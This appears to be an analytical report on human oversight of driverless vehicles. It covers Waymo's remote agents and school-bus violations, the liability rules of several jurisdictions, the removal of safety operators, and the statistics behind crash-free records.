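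Markey's office used the case to question the agent's licence, the network delay and the car's ability to reject bad advice. The licence and the delay are unlikely explanations. Waymo requires its agents to hold a driver's licence, and this one was in Michigan, so the use of staff with Philippine licences was probably irrelevant. A delay of 150 ms would hardly have mattered, because the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered "No" or described which images the agent saw.

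The third question is serious because a path that is clear at the moment can still be the wrong one. Waymo says in its letter that the system refuses unsafe paths, and the car may well have detected no people or vehicles in its path. But a child could still step into the road, which is why the law makes drivers wait for a stopped school bus. The system had stopped correctly, but it then requested a second opinion and made an illegal manoeuvre by following it.

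A wrong "No" was also much more serious than a wrong "Yes". It released the empty car while children were boarding a school bus, whereas a wrong "Yes" would have kept the car waiting for a minute or so. Waymo could ask a second agent before any answer releases a car stopped for a possible school bus. If each agent independently gave a wrong "No" once in 500 times, both would do so once in 250,000. The real benefit would be smaller, though, because the judgments of two people looking at the same poor image would not be independent.

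Five drivers on the street made the same illegal pass. That is a fair comparison with human driving, but it does little to excuse the agent, because the agent had only one question to answer and the car was already stationary.

### The software error before it

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before the Austin agent's mistake, and the company traced many of those cases to its software. Waymo explained what had gone wrong in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

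Its cars are designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After the change, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way, while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

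Two sensible rules had come into conflict, and the wrong one won. Waymo's description of the error involves no remote agent.

The first case Waymo knows of occurred on 22 September. NHTSA began investigating in October, after a media report that a Waymo car had passed a school bus in Atlanta on 22 September (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo installed a correction on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, then filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the error and reported no collisions.

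Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports five more violations in November, which the Austin school district said came after software updates. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB later began investigating another Austin case, from 25 March.

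In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator as finding that "a majority of incidents" happened after the date of the remedy.

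Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That suggests an improvement, but a count of citations can miss violations, since the first case in Waymo's own recall filing did not lead to a citation.

The Austin case of 12 January is poor evidence that the correction failed, even though it came afterward, because the car stopped for the bus and stayed there until the agent answered. Better rules about blocking buses would not have helped, but a better question, a second agent or a rule against driving past extended stop arms might have. The cause of most of the other violations since November 2025 is still unknown. NHTSA would need Waymo's remote assistance logs to tell which cars made the mistake by themselves and which followed a person's answer.

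### How many requests 70 agents can answer

Waymo publishes the number of agents on duty but not their workload. A rough calculation of the workload they could handle requires two assumptions: each request takes an agent 30 seconds, and agents spend half their time answering requests, leaving the other half for breaks and sudden peaks.

An agent working without pause could then answer 120 requests an hour. At half that pace, 70 agents could answer 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 for each of the 3,000 vehicles.

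Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour on average. On the same assumptions, the agents could answer about one request every six miles. The cars could make far fewer requests than that, because this figure is only an estimate of how many the staff could handle. It is also an average over day and night, and not every agent is certified for every type of request.

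With one agent for every 43 vehicles, Waymo cannot have a person continuously driving or closely watching each car. Agents could still help each car often. The average car drives about 190 miles a day, so if it needed an answer every six miles, it would depend on people more than 30 times a day.

Cruise, which no longer runs robotaxis, said in November 2023 that its cars started a remote assistance session every four to five miles on average. Kyle Vogt, its chief executive at the time, said the cars were in remote assistance for 2 to 4% of driving time in complex urban areas. He said they resolved many of these sessions before a person looked at them.

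If Waymo's fleet made requests at Cruise's rate, it would generate between 4,800 and 6,000 an hour. At the assumed pace, 70 agents could not answer that many, though they could answer up to 8,400 an hour if they never paused. But some requests at both companies need no answer, so we can't conclude from Waymo's staffing that its cars make requests less often than Cruise's did. Waymo would have to publish its request rate to settle the question.

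### When a whole city loses its traffic lights

Average demand for help is a poor guide to staffing when many cars need help for the same reason. A fire cut power to part of San Francisco in December 2025, and Waymo's cars stalled at dead traffic lights. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that the stalled cars blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo suspended its service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually.

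Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a human agent before crossing. The cars got through more than 7,000 dead signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the street for an answer.

This can happen quickly. If the failure affects 1,000 cars and each requests help every five minutes, they send 12,000 requests an hour. Handling each request in 30 seconds would take 100 agents working without a pause, or 200 at the more comfortable pace assumed earlier.

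The result depends heavily on how long an answer takes. The last column below assumes that 70 agents work without pause and that each car sends a new request five minutes after receiving an answer.

| Time an agent spends on each request | Agents needed for 12,000 requests an hour | Average wait with only 70 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100 | About 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 1 minute | 200 | About 8 minutes |
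| 2 minutes | 400 | About 22 minutes |

These figures are illustrative. Waymo has not said how many cars requested help at once or how long agents took to respond, and the 70 agents it reported in February may not match the number on duty in December. Those agents were also helping cars in other cities. Still, even a two-minute wait is a problem at a junction with a dead signal, and several cars waiting there can block other traffic.

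The cars were also sending similar requests. If each of 1,000 cars reached ten dead signals and asked for help at every one, the agents would receive 10,000 requests about a single power failure. One person could instead confirm the failure for the whole district, and the cars could then treat each dark signal as a four-way stop without asking. Waymo said it would move in this direction by giving its cars information about power failures. This approach would remove most of the queue, but a wrong answer about a whole district could affect hundreds of cars at once, whereas the one in Austin sent a single car past a bus.

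More agents might not have moved all 63 cars that people had to collect. Remote driving of the kind Tesla allows might have cleared some of them from the junctions if the mobile network was still working. But a remote driver can move only one car at a time, so if each move took five minutes, ten drivers would have needed a little over half an hour to clear all 63.

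## Deciding who answers for the decision

Nobody was injured when the Waymo car in Austin acted on an agent's wrong answer and passed a school bus. If it had hit a child, police and lawyers would have had to decide whether the agent, the company or both were responsible. Most traffic law would have been little help, because legislators wrote it for a driver who sits in the vehicle and makes every decision.

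### The treaty behind the person on board

Article 8 of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 United Nations treaty that covers most of Europe, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Article 13 adds that the driver must always be able to carry out any manoeuvre she needs to make. The United States never joined this treaty, but it belongs to a 1949 treaty with a similar rule.

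The treaty does not require the driver to be inside the vehicle. In the early minibus trials, though, usually only someone on board could take control quickly enough. Authorities therefore treated the onboard operator as the driver, even when the minibus had no steering wheel and the system did most of the driving. An amendment in force since March 2016 changed little for the operator. It accepted driving systems that met international technical rules or that the driver could override or switch off, so there still had to be a driver. AVENUE's assessors relied on the amended treaty when they wrote that it limited automated vehicles to Level 3.

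Eight governments, including those of France, Sweden and Russia, then proposed a larger change to the treaty, which the UN Economic Commission for Europe looks after. They wanted greater legal certainty as vehicles became more automated (UNECE, 2020). According to Tractatenblad's *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021), the new Article 34bis lets an automated driving system satisfy the requirement for a driver if the system meets a country's technical rules and its law on operating such vehicles. This applies only within that country. A third of the member countries could have blocked the change by objecting within twelve months (UK government, 2021), but too few did. It took effect on 14 July 2022 (Verdragenbank, *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*, 2021).

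Article 34bis permits a country to allow vehicles without a driver, but until the country passes the necessary law, the old rule requiring a driver applies. A project that cites the Vienna Convention today to justify keeping an operator on board should therefore be able to name the national rule that requires one. Practice was already changing before 2023. Soteropoulos, Bruck and colleagues (2023), in *Automation, public transport and Mobility as a Service*, report that most shuttles still carried an operator, while a growing number of test drives relied on a control centre alone.

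### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany passed its own law a year before the amendment took effect. Since July 2021, its Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in operating areas that the authorities have approved. The Act gives part of the driver's role to a "technical supervisor", who can approve the vehicle's manoeuvres and switch off its autonomous function. The supervisor can work from a control room and does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, because the Act requires the vehicle to be able to operate without constant monitoring.

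The Act is fairly precise about a vehicle that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the centre line is solid:

1. The vehicle brings itself to a safe stop.
2. It proposes one or more ways to continue and sends the supervisor the data she needs to judge them.
3. It alerts her early enough to leave her sufficient time.
4. She assesses the proposal and releases the manoeuvre only if the data allow her to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.
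5. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre by itself. If a manoeuvre she has ordered would endanger people, it must refuse and go to a safe stop.

In other situations the vehicle cannot handle, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre herself. She must also switch off the autonomous function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers after a safe stop.

As issued, a 2022 ordinance requires her to have a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering, as well as training from the manufacturer and a driving licence. The engineering requirement suits one of her duties, interpreting the vehicle's reports on its own condition, but experience of driving a bus would be more useful for deciding whether an oncoming lane is clear.

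The vehicle's keeper, meaning the person or company that runs it, must maintain the vehicle, make sure that somebody does the supervisor's work, and insure both the supervisor and the vehicle. The manufacturer must show that the electronics and radio link are secure.

A separate clause covers vehicles still under development and requires an on-site supervisor to monitor them constantly. This helps explain why German research shuttles kept an operator on board after 2021. A different ordinance, in force since December 2025, covers remote driving and treats the remote driver as the vehicle's driver.

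### Britain's user-in-charge

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies to vehicles that can travel "autonomously", meaning that their own equipment controls them while nobody monitors them or their surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A minibus would not qualify if its operator had to watch for cars that the sensors missed.

The Act then separates journeys by whether someone on board could drive. A "user-in-charge" is a person seated where she could take the controls while the system drives. She cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself, for example if it speeds or runs a red light, but she stays responsible for other things, such as insurance. If the system signals that she must take over, her immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out, even if she has not touched the wheel.

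A robotaxi with only passengers on board has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must oversee the journey and detect and respond to problems. Remote agents would work for this operator. A user-in-charge's immunity does not cover them, because a user-in-charge has to be in the vehicle. With or without a user-in-charge, an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the government for how the vehicle drives. The vehicle must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver.

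The government first planned to start the scheme in 2026, then postponed it to the second half of 2027. It also announced in June 2025 that small commercial pilots without a safety driver could begin in spring 2026. As of December 2026, the user-in-charge's immunity has not yet taken effect, so a person behind the wheel of an automated car in Britain should assume that ordinary traffic law applies to her.

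### California licenses the staff, Texas looks to the owner

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a sequence of permits: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, then commercial deployment. For most vehicles, a company must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, about the distance AVENUE's whole fleet covered. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would be weak evidence of safety, like Uber's clean record on its Tempe route, so the permit depends heavily on the company's "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough.

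California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a test driver to obey traffic law whether she or the system is driving. She therefore has to stop the software from breaking the law, possibly without any warning that it is about to.

For remote staff, the rules distinguish two jobs:

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Performs part or all of the driving task in real time | Gives information or advice, or new goals, without driving |
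| DMV permit | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Valid for the past three years | Valid now |
| Driving record | At most one recent violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No specific requirement |
| Training | Certified for each type of task | Certified for each type of request |

The California DMV originally proposed a permit for both jobs, as the law firm Sidley notes in *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). According to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the industry objected that the draft did not match its standards, and the department then aligned both definitions with SAE International's.

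The line between remote driving and remote assistance is still unclear. California counts recognising and classifying objects as part of the driving task, and defines a remote driver as someone who performs any part of that task in real time. On a literal reading, an agent who tells a car that an object is not a school bus is driving the car and needs a permit. She is probably better classed as an assistant, because the rules give braking, steering, acceleration and gear changes as examples of remote driving.

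Police can now send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a car breaks a traffic rule. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, says this power began on 1 July 2026 and that the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. The notice is much weaker than a ticket. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that the rules specify no penalty and leave unclear what the DMV will do with a notice. Previously, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also reduce a fleet, limit its area or hours, or order the company to put a person back in the car.

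The same rules make human help harder to count. Companies no longer have to report every "disengagement", in which the automation switched off or a test driver took over for safety, but they must report system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. The DMV fairly argued that the old reports gave no meaningful picture of safety because they included precautionary takeovers, but those takeovers were also evidence of how much a vehicle depended on its driver. The new categories also leave out most remote assistance. A stopped car counts as immobilised only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, so a car that waits for a remote agent's answer and then continues does not count.

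Texas has a much simpler rule for who gets the ticket. Since 2017, its law has treated the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic-law compliance, whether or not anyone is on board. In line with this rule, Waymo received citations as a company for the school-bus violations in Austin. A 2025 law created a state authorisation for commercial driverless services, which became compulsory in 2026 and can be suspended if a service endangers the public. Texas has no counterpart to California's permit for remote drivers.

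Both approaches are state policy. Federal regulators deal mainly with vehicle standards, defects and crash reports, while states license drivers and write traffic law. The DMV acknowledged in its reasons for the 2026 rules that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving systems.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UNECE forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must maintain a safety management system and present a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two instruments with similar content. The first is a UN Regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) as number 185, which European countries and Japan can use to approve vehicles. The second is a Global Technical Regulation, which has no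 legal force in a country until that country puts it into its own law. The United States takes part only in the Global Technical Regulation system.

The adopted rules could not apply before the last week of December 2026, because a new UN Regulation enters into force at least six months after the UN notifies the member countries. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology. The rules may eventually make it easier to compare manufacturers' safety cases across borders. National law will still govern fines, compensation and prosecution.

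### One wrong answer under three laws

A driverless car stops behind a delivery van on a street with a solid centre line and sends a remote agent a request to cross the line. The agent looks at the camera images and approves. The car pulls out and hits an oncoming cyclist, who breaks a leg. One company developed the car, owns it and employs the agent.

| | Germany | Britain, once the 2024 Act is in force | California |
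|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be fined? | The company, if its managers neglected their duty to supervise | The licensed operator or the authorised self-driving entity | Nobody under the notice itself; the DMV can restrict the company's fleet |
| Whom can the cyclist claim against? | The keeper and its insurer, without proving fault; also the agent if she was careless | The car's insurer, which can then pursue whoever was responsible | The company, for the agent's carelessness or a defect in the car |
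| Who may be prosecuted? | The agent, for negligently causing injury | The agent only under general criminal law; the company and individuals if they hid or falsified safety information | The agent or company only under general criminal law |

The agent is most exposed to prosecution in Germany, where ordinary negligence that injures someone can be a crime. Her defence would start with the sequence of duties in the Road Traffic Act. If the vehicle sent her too little data, she should have refused the manoeuvre, but the Act also required the vehicle to send her enough data and to refuse a dangerous order. If its sensors could detect the cyclist, the failure was at least partly the manufacturer's. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so a prosecutor who wanted to charge anyone besides the agent would have to identify a particular engineer or manager.

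In England, most offences covering careless injury on the road apply to a person who is driving. An agent who approves a path while the system steers is probably not driving, although no court has had to decide this under the new Act. Prosecutors could consider manslaughter if the cyclist died, but they would have to prove gross negligence. In California, too, prosecutors would normally have to prove more than ordinary carelessness.

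The cyclist's prospects of compensation follow a different pattern. In Germany the keeper is liable even without fault, up to €10 million for death and injury in a single event, twice the limit for an ordinary car. In Britain a 2018 Act requires the insurer to pay first, which is meant to spare victims a dispute about software before they receive any money. In California the cyclist may have to prove that the agent was careless or the car defective, which could require the company's logs. But state law requires the company to show that it can pay damages of up to $5 million. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* accepts insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance.

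### Time, information and authority

A common argument for protecting frontline staff is that people should be held responsible only if they had the time, information and authority to decide well. The agent in the example had time, because the car was stationary. Her information came from her screens, so if the van hid most of the oncoming lane from the car's cameras, she could not have known that the lane was clear.

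That does not excuse her. She could tell that the van hid the road, and if she was free to answer "no", she had everything she needed to give the right answer. It would excuse her only if the company had removed one of the three conditions. Its software might have shown her an old image without marking it as old. Her manager might have penalised agents who took longer than 30 seconds or refused too many requests. In cases like these, blaming her would make her the "moral crumple zone" that Elish describes.

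Applied alone, the principle could reward a company for giving its agents so little time and information that none of them was ever responsible for anything. The remedy is to hold the company responsible for the time and information it withheld. German keeper liability does this for compensation, since the cyclist receives money whether the agent, the image or the time limit was at fault. It does much less to punish the manager who set the time limit.

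Victims and police still have good reasons to want a named person responsible. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and on one call they were on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually personally contacted the company's chief executive. A person who knows she may have to explain an injury in court is also likely to look more carefully before approving a manoeuvre. And a victim may want somebody to admit the mistake, which an insurer's payment does not provide.

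Not all of these reasons support holding the agent responsible. Police at the roadside need someone who can move the car, and California now requires companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. An injured cyclist needs an insurer, because few agents could pay for a serious injury. The agent may also work abroad. The DMV has confirmed that it accepts foreign driving licences for remote staff, and a Californian court would struggle to make one of Waymo's agents in the Philippines appear.

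Deterrence is the best reason for holding the agent responsible, but it works better on a manager. An agent can take more care with a single answer, whereas the manager decides how many agents are on duty, which images they see and how long they have to respond. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides some of this deterrence by exposing individuals to prosecution when a company gives false safety information or withholds it, but it would not apply to a manager who honestly reported that her agents had ten seconds for each request.

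A city can close that gap through its contract with a driverless service, without waiting for legislators. The contract can name the manager who sets the agents' workload and time limits. It can also require the company to keep the images and question sent to the agent, and her answer, after any injury, so that investigators can check what she saw before anyone blames her.

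## Removing the operator and measuring what dependence remains

Developers usually remove the safety operator from an automated vehicle in stages. The operator moves from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, then to a car that follows behind. In the last stage, nobody watches the individual vehicle, and remote staff respond to its requests for help. Each move reduces what the operator can do and increases the time needed to do it.

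| Where the operator is | What she can do in an emergency | Evidence to require before she moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Steer and brake | Replays of her takeovers, with none in which only her steering prevented a crash |
| Passenger seat | Stop the vehicle | Replays in which no stop of hers prevented a crash, and track tests in which the vehicle loses a sensor or computer and stops safely |
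| Following car | See the problem and reach the vehicle soon afterwards | Records of where the vehicle stops and for how long, and drills with a lost connection and with the fire service |
| Control room only | Answer requests | Continuing records of all of the above, and a rule for putting her back on board |

No common standard sets these tests, so the last column is a reasonable minimum, not a legal requirement. The replays matter because a crash-free record with an operator on board leaves out the crashes the operator prevented. Engineers can use the log of each takeover to simulate what the software would have done if the operator had not intervened. Suppose an operator took over 200 times in 50,000 miles, and the simulation shows that the vehicle would have continued safely in 197 of those cases. The other three are possible crashes, or about one every 17,000 miles, and human drivers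 crash far less often than that. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the simulation predicts what other drivers would have done.

Some developers skip stages. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nuro tested its robotaxis around the clock from December 2025 with an operator in the driver's seat. Nuro also used large-scale simulation and ran the cars empty on a closed course in Las Vegas, with staged pedestrian encounters and right-of-way violations. In November 2026 it began driving in four Bay Area cities with nobody behind the wheel. Uber employees will ride next, and paying passengers are due in early 2027.

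### Tesla's monitors

Tesla tested its ride-hailing app with employees in California from 2024, with a driver supervising each car. The public service opened in Austin on 22 June 2025 with a monitor in the front passenger seat. In January 2026 the company began running a few cars with no monitor on board.

The monitors for some of those cars may only have moved to another vehicle. Futurism, a technology news site, relays a report that Tesla staff appeared to follow the robotaxis for the whole trip. *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* (The News International) says some cars still had a chase vehicle or an operator in early 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors by August.

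Tesla's reported driverless mileage can include trips followed by a chase car. The company's safety report covers miles driven since 22 January 2026 with no safety employee on board, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), and a trip with a chase car fits that definition. The effect on the total is probably small, because most of the miles are recent. Tesla had driven 380,000 miles by late July and passed one million by 3 September, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. By 18 October it had reached 3.1 million, so almost nine-tenths of the distance came after late July.

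Tesla's robotaxi service reached Dallas and Houston in April, Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, and Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. Including Austin, it operates without monitors in eight metropolitan areas. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every Tesla robotaxi still has a safety driver.

### Permits or capability?

UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (2026) attributes the Bay Area drivers to California's rules. Those rules allow driverless cars with the right permit, and Waymo had driven 82 million miles there without a driver by June 2026. A company without that permit needs a driver however good its software is.

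The size of the service areas is better evidence of capability. Tesla's Bay Area service, which uses drivers, covers about 1,100 square miles. All eight driverless areas together cover about 1,370 square miles, and the three in Florida cover only 109. UA.News, citing the news site Electrek, reports that the driverless cars mainly use low-speed routes and mostly avoid highways and the more complex parts of cities. California's permit rules don't apply in Miami, so the small zone there reflects what Tesla is confident enough to attempt.

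Permits therefore mostly explain why there is still a driver in San Francisco, while limited capability mostly explains why the zones elsewhere are small. The two causes can overlap, because a company that doubted its evidence might delay applying for a permit. A developer may also receive a permit well before it is ready to remove its drivers. Nuro received its California permit for driverless testing in May 2026 and kept its drivers for another six months. The date of any application by Tesla, and the evidence submitted with it, would be more informative than either company's press releases.

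### Norway and Singapore

Buses are further behind. Sustainable Bus' *Autonomous buses in public transport, what’s going on?* reports that Norwegian authorities approved autonomous buses without an onboard safety driver in 2025, "under defined conditions". The article does not name the route or the conditions, and approval does not prove that any bus now runs without a safety driver. A full-size automated bus has carried passengers in the Norwegian city of Stavanger since 2022, and in December 2023 it moved to a harder route with a tunnel and lane changes in heavy traffic.

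Projects elsewhere are keeping the safety driver. Gothenburg planned to start a project in August 2025 with a safety driver in the driver's seat. Munich's project scheduled test runs without passengers before a pilot in autumn 2026. The German transport companies' association expects the first market-ready vehicles in 2027.

Singapore opened a shuttle service in Punggol, a residential district, to the public on 1 April 2026, with 11 vehicles running on fixed routes. Safety operators were on board for all the invited trips before the opening, and the opening itself is not evidence that they have been removed. A second company's shuttles still carried safety operators in April, when it was inviting residents to try another route. WeRide, which supplies the Punggol vehicles, did remove operators from its shuttle in July 2025 at a Singapore resort, where the traffic is presumably much easier.

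One of the second company's shuttles hit a road divider during testing in January 2026. Singapore's transport authority concluded that the safety officer's intervention caused the crash and that the shuttle would have avoided it on its own. Removing the operator also removes such mistakes, so a fair comparison has to include them.

### Six measures of dependence

An empty driver's seat shows that nobody on board is helping, but it doesn't show how much help comes from outside the vehicle. Each of the usual measures captures only part of that outside help.

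| Measure | What it captures | How it misleads | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per kilometre | How often a person on board changes what the vehicle does | It mixes signal faults with judgement, and drops to zero when she leaves, even if her work has moved to a control room | Some research trials |
| California's disengagement reports | Takeovers and shut-offs during tests | A company that tells drivers to take over early looks worse than one that tells them to wait | California DMV, until its 2026 rules dropped the requirement |
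| Assistance requests per mile | How often the software looks for help | It includes requests that need no answer | Cruise gave a figure in 2023; Waymo and Tesla withhold theirs |
| Vehicles per agent | The most help the staff could give | Parked vehicles inflate it, and it omits chase cars and roadside crews | Waymo, in February 2026 |
| Time stranded | What late or failed help costs passengers and other traffic | Faster recovery crews reduce it with no change in the software | California collects reports of immobilised vehicles; otherwise mostly press and incident reports |
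| Crashes per million miles | The harm that software and people do together | A service can depend heavily on people and have few crashes | Waymo and Tesla; NHTSA publishes the underlying reports |

Counting registered vehicles instead of those on the road inflates the number of vehicles per agent. Texas publishes how many automated vehicles each company may run, and Tesla's entry rose from 42 in late May 2026 to 1,302 on 10 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). Teslarati notes that the register does not show how many of them carry passengers. If 400 were on the road with 20 agents on duty, there would be 20 vehicles per agent, but dividing the registered fleet by the same staff would give about 65.

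In February, Waymo had 43 vehicles per remote agent. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo now runs more than 4,000 vehicles in 15 cities. With the same 70 agents, the ratio would be about 57. That would suggest that each car needs less help, provided cars wait no longer for an answer. A company can also raise the ratio by making cars wait longer, so the figure should be reported with the waiting time.

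Requests for help per mile would measure dependence most directly if companies counted only the requests that a person answered. Tesla and Waymo both called their figures trade secrets. Senator Markey found Tesla's refusal to disclose them "especially concerning" because its staff may also drive the cars, Futurism reports.

### How much a clean record proves

Companies often report that a bad event, such as a crash, has never happened. The "rule of three", which also gave the limit for Uber's 50,000 Tempe trips, turns such a record into an upper limit on the event's true rate. If crashes happen at random at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of driving N miles without one is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN reaches about 3. After N miles without a crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is therefore about 3/N.

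| Distance with no event of a given kind | Highest rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 341 km (the whole Koppl trial) | One per 114 km |
| 46,262 miles (Tesla in Miami) | One per 15,400 miles |
| 113,000 miles (Tesla in rain) | One per 38,000 miles |
| 380,000 miles (Tesla to July 2026) | One per 127,000 miles |
| 3.3 million miles (Tesla in late October 2026) | One per 1.1 million miles |
| 271.3 million miles (Waymo to June 2026) | One per 90 million miles |

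Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities are involved in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles (426,000 km). The Koppl minibus would have had to drive 1.28 million km without an injury crash to show, at this confidence level, that its rate was lower. At 341 km a season, that would take more than 3,700 seasons, so a trial this small can reveal faults but can't show that the vehicle is safe.

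Tesla's July 2026 claim had the same weakness. An executive told investors that the fleet had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The blog Live in the Future (2026) calculated that a human driver would have had a 35% chance of the same result, and that Tesla needed nearly three times the distance.

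Tesla now has about nine times the earlier distance. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports that the company's live counter shows 3.3 million miles with no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists hit. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the 3.1 million miles in its report. If the comparison is fair, the absence of injuries is very unlikely to be luck. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had only 0.52 crashes with pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance, so an average driver would have had a 59% chance of hitting none. Tesla would need to drive about 18 million miles without hitting a pedestrian or cyclist before that record was good evidence that its cars hit them less often than human drivers do.

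According to Tesla Mag, Tesla's injury figure includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone went to hospital. The robotaxi was hardly to blame, but human crash statistics include stationary, blameless drivers, so a fair comparison has to leave them out of the human estimate too. Counting that crash would raise the highest plausible rate from one injury crash per 1.1 million miles to one per 700,000.

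The rule also assumes that the rate stays constant, but developers keep changing their software and the streets where they operate. For example, the two million miles Tesla has driven in Austin are weak evidence about the rate in Miami.

The table's whole-fleet row is hypothetical for Waymo, because its cars have been in about three crashes with a serious injury or death. Allowing for those three, the highest plausible rate is about one per 35 million miles, compared with one per 4.8 million for human drivers.

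The rule does apply to individual cities where Waymo reports no such crash. In Los Angeles, 67 million miles without one put the rate below 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Austin, 21 million miles give an upper limit of 0.14, only just below the human rate of 0.17. In Atlanta, the limit is 0.35 and the human rate is 0.22, so the "100%" reduction that Waymo lists there could easily be due to chance.

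### Waymo's crash record

Over 271.3 million miles without a driver, Waymo reports these rates per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. It calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and the distance driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human injury figure, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Waymo publishes the data behind the results, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method.

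Koopman argues that such dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down rare failures, traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The freeway problems of November 2026 support his argument. Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reports that California barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars entered active construction zones, and that the company then paused freeway service nationwide and filed two recalls. The comparison leaves out these incidents because it covers only surface streets, and driving into a construction zone without hitting anyone would not count as a crash anyway.

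Infobae also reports the criticism that the benchmark's average human drivers include people who are distracted or in old cars, so Waymo's advantage might mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. Such braking could explain some of the advantage, but braking for the car ahead would mainly prevent rear-end collisions. Waymo's largest gain is at junctions, where it reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. The reduction is only 48% in front-to-rear crashes, which include those where another driver hits the Waymo car. Waymo acknowledges that a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be valuable but says the mileage data for it do not exist.

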